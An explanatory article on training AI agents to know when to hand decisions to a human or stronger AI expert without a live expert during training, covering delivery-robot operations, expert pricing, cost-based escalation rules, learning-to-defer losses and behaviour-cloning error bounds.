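# Training AI agents to use expert help without a live expert: costs, methods and evidence

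## What does it mean to train an agent to use an expert without having one present?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as controlling robots, playing games, or writing and repairing software, by taking a series of actions. Some can hand a decision to a human or a stronger AI system when they can't manage alone. An agent has to learn when to do this, and the obvious way to teach it is to let it ask many times during training and see when asking helped. But someone has to answer each time, which takes time or money. This is why people are interested in training an agent to use an expert who will be available only after it is deployed.

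Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, uses this arrangement for more than 20 robots that deliver orders from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district. The company says the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, according to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). Remote operators handle the rest. People in the industry interviewed for *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025) described operators stepping in over blocked routes, lost connections and other interruptions. One operator could look after two or three robots when the Seoul service began in February 2025, and can now look after more than 20. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the current monitoring system gives them a task only when a robot needs intervention.

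The robot here is the *novice*, the agent that does the task and may ask for help. The operator is the *expert*, a human or AI system that does the task better than the novice, but each consultation takes money or time, or causes a delay. A *query* is one request for the expert's decision. The *coordination policy* is the rule that decides, at each step, whether the novice or the expert chooses the next action. In Seoul, it is whatever rule the monitoring system uses to decide when to call an operator. The robot drives nearly all of its distance alone, so it is a novice only relative to the operator, on the stretches where it gets stuck.

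One query can cover several steps. An operator might tell the robot to back up, go round the parked van and carry on, and the robot then does these in order. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the novice likewise stores the expert's advice as a queue of actions and needs a new query only when the queue runs out.

Driving and knowing when to hand over control are separate skills. The American firm Serve Robotics cut human interventions by a third with a new navigation model, according to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*. That model improved the novice, but a better novice still needs a coordination policy, which needs its own training.

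### States, actions and rewards

Most of the research describes an agent's work in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to base a decision on. For a delivery robot, it might include the robot's position, its speed and what is in front of it, though a real robot sees only the part of the state that its sensors detect. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as steering left or braking. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going. The delivery robot might gain ten points on arrival, lose a hundredth of a point for every second on the road and lose fifty points for a collision. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a trip from the shop to the customer. A *policy* is the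 rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the rule so that episodes bring in more reward. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) uses much the same terms for assigning patients to physicians.

The coordination policy fits this scheme, with only two actions, "novice" and "expert". Its reward is the task's reward minus a penalty for using the expert's help. *Problem setting*, in the documentation of duo-ai, a software package for pairs of agents, describes the usual set-up, in which the coordination policy is part of the novice. The policy can therefore use the novice's observations and internal computations, but the expert is a black box. In principle, any method that can train a robot to drive can train a coordination policy to ask for help. But such a method has to try the action "expert" and observe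 the result, and without an expert in training there is no result to observe.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. For example, a robot trained on dry pavements may then have to cross snow. Gawas and colleagues explain that shift can also compound. A policy that has learned by copying an expert makes a small error, which leads to a state that the expert's examples never covered, and further errors follow. Danesh and colleagues add that, for agents that get help, the expert's intervention can itself cause shift. An operator may steer the robot into a courtyard that it would never have entered alone, and the robot has to carry on from there.

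### In training, in use, or both

Whether an expert is present while the agent learns is a separate question from whether one is present while it works. People often confuse the two because both kinds of agent "ask for help".

The best-known source of the confusion is active learning, in which a model chooses which examples an expert should label so that the developer pays for fewer labels. The expert's job ends with training, and the finished model works alone. Much the same is true of the agent trained to drive a simulated car in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014). When unsure, it stopped and asked a human teacher to demonstrate the right action. It asked less as demonstrations accumulated, and training was complete once it could do the task repeatedly without asking. Its rule for asking was only a training aid, whereas the Seoul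 robots' operators stay on duty after training.

Danesh and colleagues point out that in active learning, the rule for asking operates only on training situations, so it isn't subject to distribution shift. A coordination policy is used mostly after training, on tasks that the novice may handle badly, which makes it much harder to check beforehand.

A single system can have both kinds of helper. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) built an agent that looks for objects in photorealistic scans of homes, following instructions such as "find a towel in the kitchen". A *teacher* corrects the agent only during training, while an *advisor* answers its requests for help both during and after training. The advisor gives short directions ("turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left") until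 the agent has used a fixed number of requests.

| | Expert present in use | No expert in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert present in training** | The advisor of Nguyen and colleagues | Active learning; Chernova and Veloso's teacher |
| **No expert in training** | The agents of Danesh and colleagues | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

### Four ways to train a coordination policy

If an agent will have an expert available once deployed, its developer must decide what the agent learns from during training. Danesh and colleagues sort earlier work by the supervision it requires. Their categories, with simulated experts treated as a separate case, give four training regimes.

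A *live expert* answers the novice's questions while it trains. For example, an operator sits at the console while a new robot practises, and takes over whenever the robot requests help. A person or an expensive system must be on call throughout training, but in return the developer gets answers exactly where the novice runs into difficulty.

Training on *records* of past expert decisions requires an archive, and often the correct answers as well, but no expert on call. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), each record contains a case, its correct label and the expert's decision. A hospital's old chest X-rays would work if each came with a radiologist's reading and a confirmed diagnosis. Labels that mark certain states as dangerous also belong in this category, because someone with the relevant knowledge supplied them in advance, though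 Danesh and colleagues list them as a separate kind of supervision. Any archive is limited to the situations it covers, so a log of operators' interventions has no data on streets where no robot has yet been.

How much that weakness matters depends on the expert. Gawas and colleagues compared training on a single round of demonstrations with a procedure that returns to the expert to ask what to do in the states the learner reaches. Returning to the expert helped mainly when the expert knew in advance how uncertain events would turn out, which the learner could not know. With the other kinds of expert they tried, a single round worked well. Their learner was copying how the expert did the task, so the result applies only loosely to agents that learn when to ask for help.

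A developer can also build a *simulated expert*, a trained model or a program that stands in for the real one. Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, placed simulated human assistants around scanned homes. Each assistant knows only certain routes, and gives a lost agent a written direction and a picture of where it should end up. The wording came from a public dataset of 21,567 crowdsourced directions, and once the assistants were built, they could answer any number of queries for free. Collecting directions is the main expense in building such a world. Having a separate direction for every pair of N locations takes on the order of N² directions. Nguyen and Daumé prove that on the order of N log N are enough if the agent can chain about log N directions per trip and follows each one perfectly. For 125 locations, the average in their buildings, that is roughly 870 directions instead of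 15,600, ignoring constant factors. The simulated expert must resemble the real one in the ways that affect what the agent learns, since an agent trained with an assistant that always replies gets no practice with one that doesn't.

The last regime uses *no expert information at all*. The novice learns only from its training tasks and its own inner workings, and the expert becomes available after training. For example, an agent might practise alone on one set of video-game levels and then face unfamiliar levels with a stronger player on call. The developer has neither the expert nor the test tasks while training the coordination policy. Danesh and colleagues call this problem YRC-0, where YRC stands for "yield-or-request control". Their experiments use simulated experts only in the final tests, after training.

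Whether the expert is live or simulated affects the developer's budget more than the algorithm, which receives answers either way. Developers can also use several training regimes in turn. Danesh and colleagues, for example, suggest training without an expert first, so that a live expert who joins later has fewer queries to answer.

### Two meanings of "offline"

An agent trains *offline with respect to the expert* when it trains without a live expert. It may use records, a simulated expert, or no expert information at all. It can still practise in its environment without limit, for example by driving a simulated robot, as long as no person has to answer its questions.

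In reinforcement learning, "offline" has an established meaning that is stricter in a different respect. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, and has no environment to practise in.

An agent can be trained without practice, without a live expert, or without either. Mozannar and Sontag's model has neither, since it learns from a finished archive and never queries anyone. Active learning often uses a fixed pool of examples with a live expert to label them. YRC-0 lets the agent practise freely but gives it no expert. The difference determines what an agent can learn. By practising without an operator, a delivery robot could learn where it tends to get stuck, but not whether an operator would get it out.

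### How the problem took shape

The idea that a learning agent should ask for help when it is unsure is about thirty years old. Chernova and Veloso recount that in Clouse's 1996 "Ask For Help" framework, an agent requested advice when its estimates for all the available actions were about equal. Their own method, confidence-based autonomy, first appeared in 2009 and had the agent stop and ask if a state was either unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state was unfamiliar if it was far from anything the teacher had demonstrated, with the limit set at three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. It was ambiguous if similar past states called for different actions, which lowered the confidence of the classifier that chose the action. In a driving simulator, this method took fewer demonstrations than letting the teacher decide when to demonstrate. But the teacher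 also had to correct mistakes that the agent made without asking, and Chernova and Veloso found those corrections critical to good performance.

Another line of work concerns classification, where a model labels one case at a time and handing over a case does not change the next one. Researchers had studied classifiers that may decline to answer since at least 1970. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that declining is useful only if whoever gets the case does better. If a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma but the doctor is worse, the model should make the prediction even when it is uncertain. They used the term *learning to defer* for training a model to choose, case by case, between its own prediction and an expert's. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a training objective whose ideal solution is also the best possible division of cases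 between model and expert. Later work extends the approach to pools of experts, and Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues report in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that existing methods get worse as the pool grows.

Work on navigation agents in 2018 and 2019 extended deferral to long tasks in which the expert remains available after training. The 2018 advisor was always available and spoke in templates. Help became less convenient in 2019, when the assistants gave directions in ordinary English and could help only an agent that came near them. Nguyen and Daumé's agent completed 47% of its tasks in homes it had never seen.

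All of these systems had an expert, a simulation of one or an archive to learn from. Khanh Nguyen, who worked on both navigation projects, was among the researchers who removed all three in 2025 with YRC-0. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), treats the ability to recognise likely failure in a new situation and yield control as a critical component of AI safety. Tu Trinh, another member of the team, has since co-written *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents know when to ask a human for help.

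## What does consulting an expert cost, and when is it worth paying?

Besides the fee, consulting an expert takes time. The agent may have to wait for the answer, a person who answers may have to interrupt other work, and someone has to be on duty even when no agent asks anything. How much each matters depends on the kind of expert.

### What experts charge

Specialists are the most expensive. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI models, was advertising $110 to $250 an hour for physicians in September 2026 (Dagens PS, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*). A dermatologist could already earn the top rate in January (Mint, *Job seekers find a new source of income*). Some lawyers cost more. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, compared with up to $120 for software engineers (PYMNTS, *AI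 Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg). The platform DataAnnotation advertises a lower starting rate for medical experts, $50 an hour, on an undated recruiting page.

These figures are what the experts earn, and the buyer pays more. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. Its clients therefore seem to pay roughly a third more than the experts receive. They also can't always get the hours they want. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the AI labs' demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

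People who operate robots remotely earn less. Figure AI (2026), which makes humanoid robots, offered its "robot pilots" $35 to $40 an hour in March, and an undated listing, 1X's *Robot Operator*, offers $23 to $32. Here too, wages are a poor guide to what a buyer pays. Encord, a San Francisco startup that records people operating robot arms, charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026). That price has to cover the equipment, a furnished replica of an American home and the many failed attempts that operators delete. A stuck robot needs a much less polished answer, so $1,000 an hour is too high an estimate for ordinary queries.

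When the expert is an AI model, the developer usually reaches it through an API (an interface between programs) and pays by the *token*, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens returned, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In September, sending text to a rival model cost $10 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If an agent sends Fable 5.2 a 10,000-token description of its situation and gets 1,000 tokens back, the query costs 12 cents.

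The same exchange with Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, costs 0.15 cents, or one eightieth as much. Anthropic sells this pairing as an "advisor strategy", in which cheaper models call more capable ones. The expert model is expensive compared with the novice it helps, though still cheap compared with a human expert.

### Waiting, interruption and availability

Anthropic's prices also show what some customers will pay to avoid waiting. Fast mode for Fable 5.2 costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. If the ordinary answer took 30 seconds, fast mode would save at most 18 seconds for an extra 12 cents, or at least $24 per hour saved. That is worth paying only if an hour's delay costs the agent's owner more. Batch processing halves the price for work that can wait, so it suits a developer who wants answers for a stored archive, but not an agent that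 needs an answer before its next step.

Waiting does less harm if the agent can do something sensible in the meantime. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its driverless taxis get advice within "a matter of seconds" of requesting it, on average. The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck with no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This would delay the load without hurting anyone.

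An interruption adds little time when the operator's whole job is answering, but a radiologist interrupted while reading a scan also needs time to get back into it. If that took two minutes, a 30-second question would take up two and a half minutes of the radiologist's time and cost five times as much as 30 seconds at the hourly rate.

Keeping someone available costs money whether or not any agent asks for help. Aurora covers its trucks day and night with 12-hour shifts, and each person alternates between three and four shifts a week, an average of 42 hours. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes four employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Operators also need managers. In November, Figure was looking for a night coordinator to schedule operators and assign robots to tasks, at $40 to $45 an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *US startup offers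 up to $45 an hour to 'babysit' humanoid robots*.

Sharing operators across a fleet lowers this cost. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 106 seconds of agent time per ride, or about a dollar at Figure's lowest rate for robot pilots. Waymo probably pays less, since about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

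Waymo keeps the number of requests confidential, so outsiders can't turn this into a cost per query. An operator who is busy a quarter of the time costs four times as much per query as one who is always busy. But if operators are always busy, vehicles have to wait. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available when its operators have too much to do. Making fewer robotaxis available loses fares, which are also part of the cost of help.

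### How training multiplies the bill

An agent can't ask selectively until it has learned when asking helps. Learning to defer has the same problem. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that its standard methods need every expert's output on every training example. With 50,000 examples and three experts, that makes 150,000 queries, many of them on cases the finished system would handle itself. DeSalvo and colleagues observe that this defeats the purpose of deferral, which is to use experts sparingly.

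Agents that act step by step can incur similar costs. Suppose a novice trains for one million steps and asks the expert on 10% of them. At 30 seconds each, the 100,000 queries would take about 833 hours and cost about $41,700 at $50 an hour. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks. Without waiting for a person's answers, a simulator running 1,000 steps a second would finish the million steps in about 17 minutes.

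The 10% figure may be too low. A coordination policy that starts out choosing at random between "novice" and "expert" picks the expert half the time, so the first 100,000 steps alone would use 50,000 queries. Developers also rarely train only once, because they try different settings or check that a good result wasn't luck. Five runs would cost about $208,000 if each needed fresh answers.

The cost of 100,000 queries varies widely with the expert. The human rows in this table assume 30 seconds per query, and the API row assumes the 12-cent exchange described above.

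| Expert | Price | One query | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert, lowest rate at DataAnnotation | $50 an hour (undated) | $0.42 | $41,700 |
| Physician at Mercor | $110–250 an hour (September 2026) | $0.92–2.08 | $91,700–208,300 |
| Robot pilot at Figure AI | $35–40 an hour (March 2026) | $0.29–0.33 | $29,200–33,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 per million tokens (November 2026) | $0.12 | $12,000 |

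The API is the cheapest of these, but a Haiku 5.5 novice would cost only $1,500 for all million steps. The expert would decide one step in ten but account for almost 90% of the total cost.

The human totals include wages but not recruitment fees, interruptions or idle time. But a company that already has operators on duty could use their quiet hours for training at little extra cost.

### When a single question is worth asking

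Whether an agent should ask about a particular decision depends on how likely it is to be wrong and what a mistake would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule. Let c_l be the escalation cost, which the agent's owner pays whenever the agent asks. Let c_w be the error cost, which the owner pays if the agent acts alone and gets it wrong. A correct action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the agent would be right, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while asking always costs c_l. Asking is therefore cheaper when

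c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

An agent should ask when its chance of being right is below a threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of asking. If asking costs $1 and an error costs $4, the threshold is 75%. An agent with a 70% chance of being right expects to lose $1.20 by acting, so it should ask. With an 80% chance it expects to lose 80 cents, so it should act. The threshold rises to 90% if an error costs ten times as much as asking, and to 98% if it costs fifty times as much. If an error costs no more than asking, the agent should never ask.

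For the same task, the confidence threshold below which an agent should ask depends on the expert's price. Suppose an error costs $10. With the $50-an-hour expert, who costs 42 cents a query, the agent should ask unless it is at least 96% likely to be right. With a physician at $250 an hour, the threshold falls to 79%, and with Fable 5.2 it rises to about 99%. A coordination policy trained for one price will ask too much or too little at another, unless the developer can adjust it.

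The rule assumes that the expert is always right and that both costs are known and fixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. For an agent that takes many steps, they nearly always depend on the context. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn might lose a minute, or it might fall down a flight of steps and be destroyed. The error cost has to include all the mistake's consequences, which are hard to work out in advance.

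This calculation doesn't require a live expert. The probability p describes the novice, and the developer can estimate the costs. If the novice could accurately judge its own chances in every new situation, it could follow the rule without asking anyone a question in training.

In practice the agent's estimate of its chance of success may be biased. Suppose it overestimates by a constant μ, so that it estimates p + μ when the true probability is p. It then asks for help only when p is below the threshold minus μ. If the right threshold is 75%, an agent that is overconfident by ten percentage points asks only when its true chance is below 65%, and one that is underconfident by ten points asks whenever its true chance is below 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction, and in their experiments some language models were overconfident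 and others underconfident.

The cost of a bias in the agent's confidence depends on how many decisions fall between the right threshold for asking and the one the agent effectively applies. Suppose the agent's true chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If asking costs $1 and an error costs $4, the best policy costs an average of 87.5 cents per decision, and a ten-point bias in either direction adds only 2 cents. If an error costs $50, the threshold rises to 98% and the best policy costs 99 cents. Ten points of overconfidence then add 25 cents per decision, but ten points of underconfidence add only 1 cent, because the best policy already asks almost every time. When errors are expensive, a developer who can't tell which way the estimate leans should make the agent more willing to ask.

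### When a live expert pays for the training

The training bill comes all at once, while the savings arrive a little at a time, with each deployed task. To find out whether a live expert is worth hiring for training, a developer has to compare the resulting coordination policy with the best one available without a live expert. Suppose the live expert's involvement saves q queries per task and prevents e errors per task. The saving per task is then q × c_l + e × c_w. Over N deployed tasks, a training bill of B pays for itself when

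N × (q × c_l + e × c_w) > B.

In the invented example, B is about $41,700. Suppose the better policy saves two queries per task, worth 83 cents, and prevents one $10 error in every 100 tasks, worth another 10 cents per task. Together these save 93 cents per task, so the developer breaks even after about 44,600 tasks.

The expert's price has little effect on the break-even point. If the same expert helps in training and in use, a higher fee raises both the training bill and the later savings. Without the errors, the price would cancel out completely, because saving two queries per task would recover 100,000 training queries after 50,000 tasks at any price. With the errors included, break-even comes at about 35,300 tasks for Fable 5.2 and 48,800 for the $250-an-hour physician, whose queries cost 17 times as much. This holds only if each policy still saves two queries per task, which a developer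 would have to check.

A price change after training has more effect. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than the $10 and $50 per million tokens it charged for Fable 5.1. A developer who trained at the old price would have expected to break even after 37,500 tasks. At the new price, each avoided query saves less money, so breaking even would take about 44,100 tasks.

The cost of errors can matter far more. If the one error prevented in every 100 tasks cost $1,000 instead of $10, each task would save $10.83 on average, which would cover the original $41,700 after about 3,850 tasks.

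For a high-volume service, even a tiny improvement can justify the bill. Waymo's fleet completes 44,600 rides in under 19 hours. Over a year of more than 20 million rides, saving a fifth of a cent per ride would recover the $41,700 bill. However, the savings count only until the policy needs replacing. A new navigation model may change where a vehicle gets stuck, and the developer may have to pay for training again.

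A robot that inspects dams 500 times a year would take 89 years to reach 44,600 tasks. If its policy lasted three years, or 1,500 inspections, training with a live expert would have to save about $28 per inspection to recover the $41,700. It might save that much if a missed crack cost enough. Otherwise the owner would do better to train the robot without a live expert and let it ask for help too often, since the $41,700 would pay for 66 queries per inspection.

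## What can an agent learn from records of expert decisions?

Many organisations that employ experts already keep records of their decisions, such as a hospital's X-ray readings or a robot company's log of interventions. These decisions have already been paid for, and a developer can train on them repeatedly without consulting the experts again. An agent can learn to copy an expert from recorded actions alone, but to learn who should handle a case, it also needs some way to tell whether the expert was right.

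### Copying the expert

In *behaviour cloning*, a developer uses supervised learning to train a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. Each record pairs a state with the action the expert took, and the model learns to predict the action from the state. The method needs no reward or simulator. It also suits skills that are hard to put into words. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

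The same method can train a coordination policy. An operator's log records whether the robot or the operator was in control at each moment, and a model can learn to predict this. But the model will reproduce whatever rule people followed when they made the log. If operators stepped in too readily, or their time was cheaper then, an agent using the cloned policy will ask for help too often.

Cloning the expert's driving is more useful, since a better novice needs less help. The main worry is that errors compound, because the records cover only the states that the expert reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell had published a year earlier. Let T be the number of steps in an episode. Let e be the clone's error rate, meaning how often it departs from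 the expert's choice, averaged over the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

clone's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T² × e.

With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the extra loss can reach 100, the maximum for an episode. A 1% error rate over 100 steps gives one expected error per episode. If that error always comes at the first step and the clone never recovers, it incurs the full loss at every step. Without compounding, the extra loss would be only T × e, or 1.

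Errors do less damage in most tasks. If the clone has a steady 1% chance of an error at each step, and the first error ruins the rest of the episode, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. If it could always recover within five steps, it would lose at most five steps per error. But for the bound to guarantee that the clone loses on average at most one more step than the expert, its error rate must be no higher than one in 10,000 for 100 steps, and one in a million for 1,000 steps.

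The same problem affects language-model agents that learn to use websites from a stronger model's records. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that such records contain only the states that the stronger model reached. An agent that clicks the wrong link may land on a page that the stronger model never opened.

### When longer episodes do no harm

The T² bound became a standard argument for having a live expert correct the learner in the states the learner reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the penalty for long episodes can disappear without a live expert. They analysed cloning with the *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the expert's action. The loss is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers already train most language models with this loss.

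Suppose the developer has n recorded episodes and N candidate policies to choose from, and an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's expected reward − clone's expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

The formula does not include episode length, so with 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ = 5%, the clone falls short by at most 8.5% of R whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because a real neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies.

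The proof uses whole episodes instead of single steps. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the expert's records are enough to estimate it. A disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R, however early it comes. Foster and colleagues show that with log-loss training, the chance of a disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the episode's length.

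This is compatible with the classical bound, which starts from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues start from a given number of recorded episodes. Episode length still matters if the agent earns reward at every step, because R then grows with T. But the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis of cloning.

The result requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same state, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that the clone use the same network at every step instead of a separate one for each. Foster and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, and the shortfall didn't grow as they lengthened the episodes. However, they gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert, which ensured that the clone could represent the expert's policy.

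A novice often can't match the expert exactly, because the expert may be a larger model, or a person who sees things that the novice's sensors miss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied cloning when none of the policies the novice could learn matches the expert. The clone's behaviour can then differ from the expert's by much more than the best available policy's does, and the ratio between these two differences can grow with the length of the episode. They prove that any method that adds up a loss for each step has this problem. Methods that avoid it exist in theory, but take too much computation to be practical.

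Inconsistent experts also make cloning harder. Two operators might pass the same parked van on different sides, or one operator might choose a different side on different days. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts act partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, in which case halving it takes four times as many records.

An agent that copies an expert's continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor forces, almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system where disturbances would die out by themselves. This affects any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a simple, smooth policy.

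One remedy is *action chunking*, where the robot commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the worst-case growth over T steps at 2^T for ordinary cloning and (k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks of k actions. Over 20 steps, chunks of four reduce the factor from about a million to about 3,000. A policy that acts one step at a time but on old observations achieves the same reduction, so the benefit in this analysis doesn't come from planning ahead. Another remedy is to replace the continuous range of actions with a fixed set. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the effect of rounding then grows only polynomially with T, if the system is stable and the policy sufficiently smooth.

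These worst cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Foster and colleagues' walker has continuous actions, but its clones did no worse over longer episodes. In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors mattered significantly only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. A developer with plenty of consistent records can reasonably try cloning first. Whether live correction is better value depends partly on how the expert charges. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) find that it has an advantage when they count cost per state instead of per episode.

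### Learning who should decide

A clone learns what the expert does, but not when the expert is worth asking. Learning to defer addresses that directly, for tasks where each case stands alone. Let x, y and m stand for the case, the correct label and the expert's answer in one of Mozannar and Sontag's records. Their system has a classifier h, which predicts a label, and a rejector r, which decides whether to hand the case over. The *deferral loss* for one case is

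[h(x) ≠ y] if the system keeps the case, and
[m ≠ y] + c if it hands the case over.

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, and c is the loss from a query as a fraction of the loss from an error. The goal is to minimize the average loss over all cases.

The best rule is to hand over a case when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the expert's by more than c, the cost of a query as a fraction of the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is this rule for an expert who never errs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of reading an X-ray correctly, a radiologist has an 85% chance, an error costs 1 and a query costs 0.10. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 0.20 and handing it over has an expected cost of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the model should keep it even though the radiologist is more accurate.

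Standard training can't minimise this loss directly. It improves a network through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no decision, so the count of errors gives no hint about which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add an output called "defer" to the ordinary labels and train all the outputs together, as probabilities that sum to one. If queries are free, the training loss for each record is

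−log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer).

Training raises the probability of the correct label on every record, but raises the probability of "defer" only on records where the expert was right. Suppose that for some kind of case the most likely label is correct 70% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. With enough data, the system's probabilities settle at 0.7/1.9 (37%) for that label and 0.9/1.9 (47%) for "defer", so it correctly defers to the expert.

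Training the classifier and rejector together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model can separate labels only with a straight line. A model trained alone has to use one line for both groups and is likely to fit neither. With the deferral loss, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and the model can learn from the records which kinds of cases this helps with.

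Standard training needs the expert's answer on every example because, without m in the formula, the developer can't tell whether to raise the probability of "defer". With several experts, the loss has a similar term for each. DeSalvo and colleagues write it as a sum over experts of (1 − c_k) × ℓ_k, where c_k is 1 if expert k got the example wrong and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_k is small when the system favours sending the case to expert k. If one expert's answer is missing, the developer can't compute that expert's term. Real archives have many such gaps, because hospitals don't ask every radiologist to read every X-ray.

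If expert answers are missing at random, a developer can correct for the gaps by weighting. When an expert had a one-in-four chance of seeing each example, each of that expert's answers counts four times, and the total is right on average. DeSalvo and colleagues use such weights in a method that chooses which live experts to query. Another approach uses the current model to estimate the missing answers, retrains the model and repeats. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one such system, Probabilistic L2D.

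Records also have gaps when experts receive extra information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both the expert and the information to give them. For many cases, nobody has recorded how the expert would have answered with that information. But every record shows how the expert did under one standard condition, so incomplete records still improve the estimates.

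### Filling an archive from a few answers

A developer might have only a few dozen answers from each expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses such answers to generate more answers for each expert. One network is trained on a large set of images with known correct labels to turn each image into a compact list of features. A second network is given a few of an expert's past answers alongside the correct ones, and predicts whether that expert would label a new image correctly.

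Because there are few expert answers, this network also trains on images the expert never labelled. When it is at least 95% confident in its prediction for a lightly altered image, it learns to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted version.

Once trained, the model fills in every expert's answer for every image. If it predicts that the expert would be right, it uses the correct label, and otherwise it picks a wrong label at random. An ordinary deferral system is then trained on the completed archive and can adapt to a new expert from 50 past answers.

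Ramgolam and colleagues tried between 2 and 250 labelled examples per class for each expert, so 20 to 2,500 answers on a dataset with ten classes. This is how their full system did with around 100:

| Images | Answers per expert | Model alone | Expert alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 76.3% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
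| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 86 | 74.8% | 86.9% | 92.9% |

These results were close to those of the same system trained on all the experts' true answers. However, the ten experts were synthetic, and on the ten-class datasets each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. Two examples per class are enough to describe such an expert completely. With two examples of each kind of finding, a radiologist who is right 85% of the time on every kind would have a 72% chance of looking perfect on any given one.

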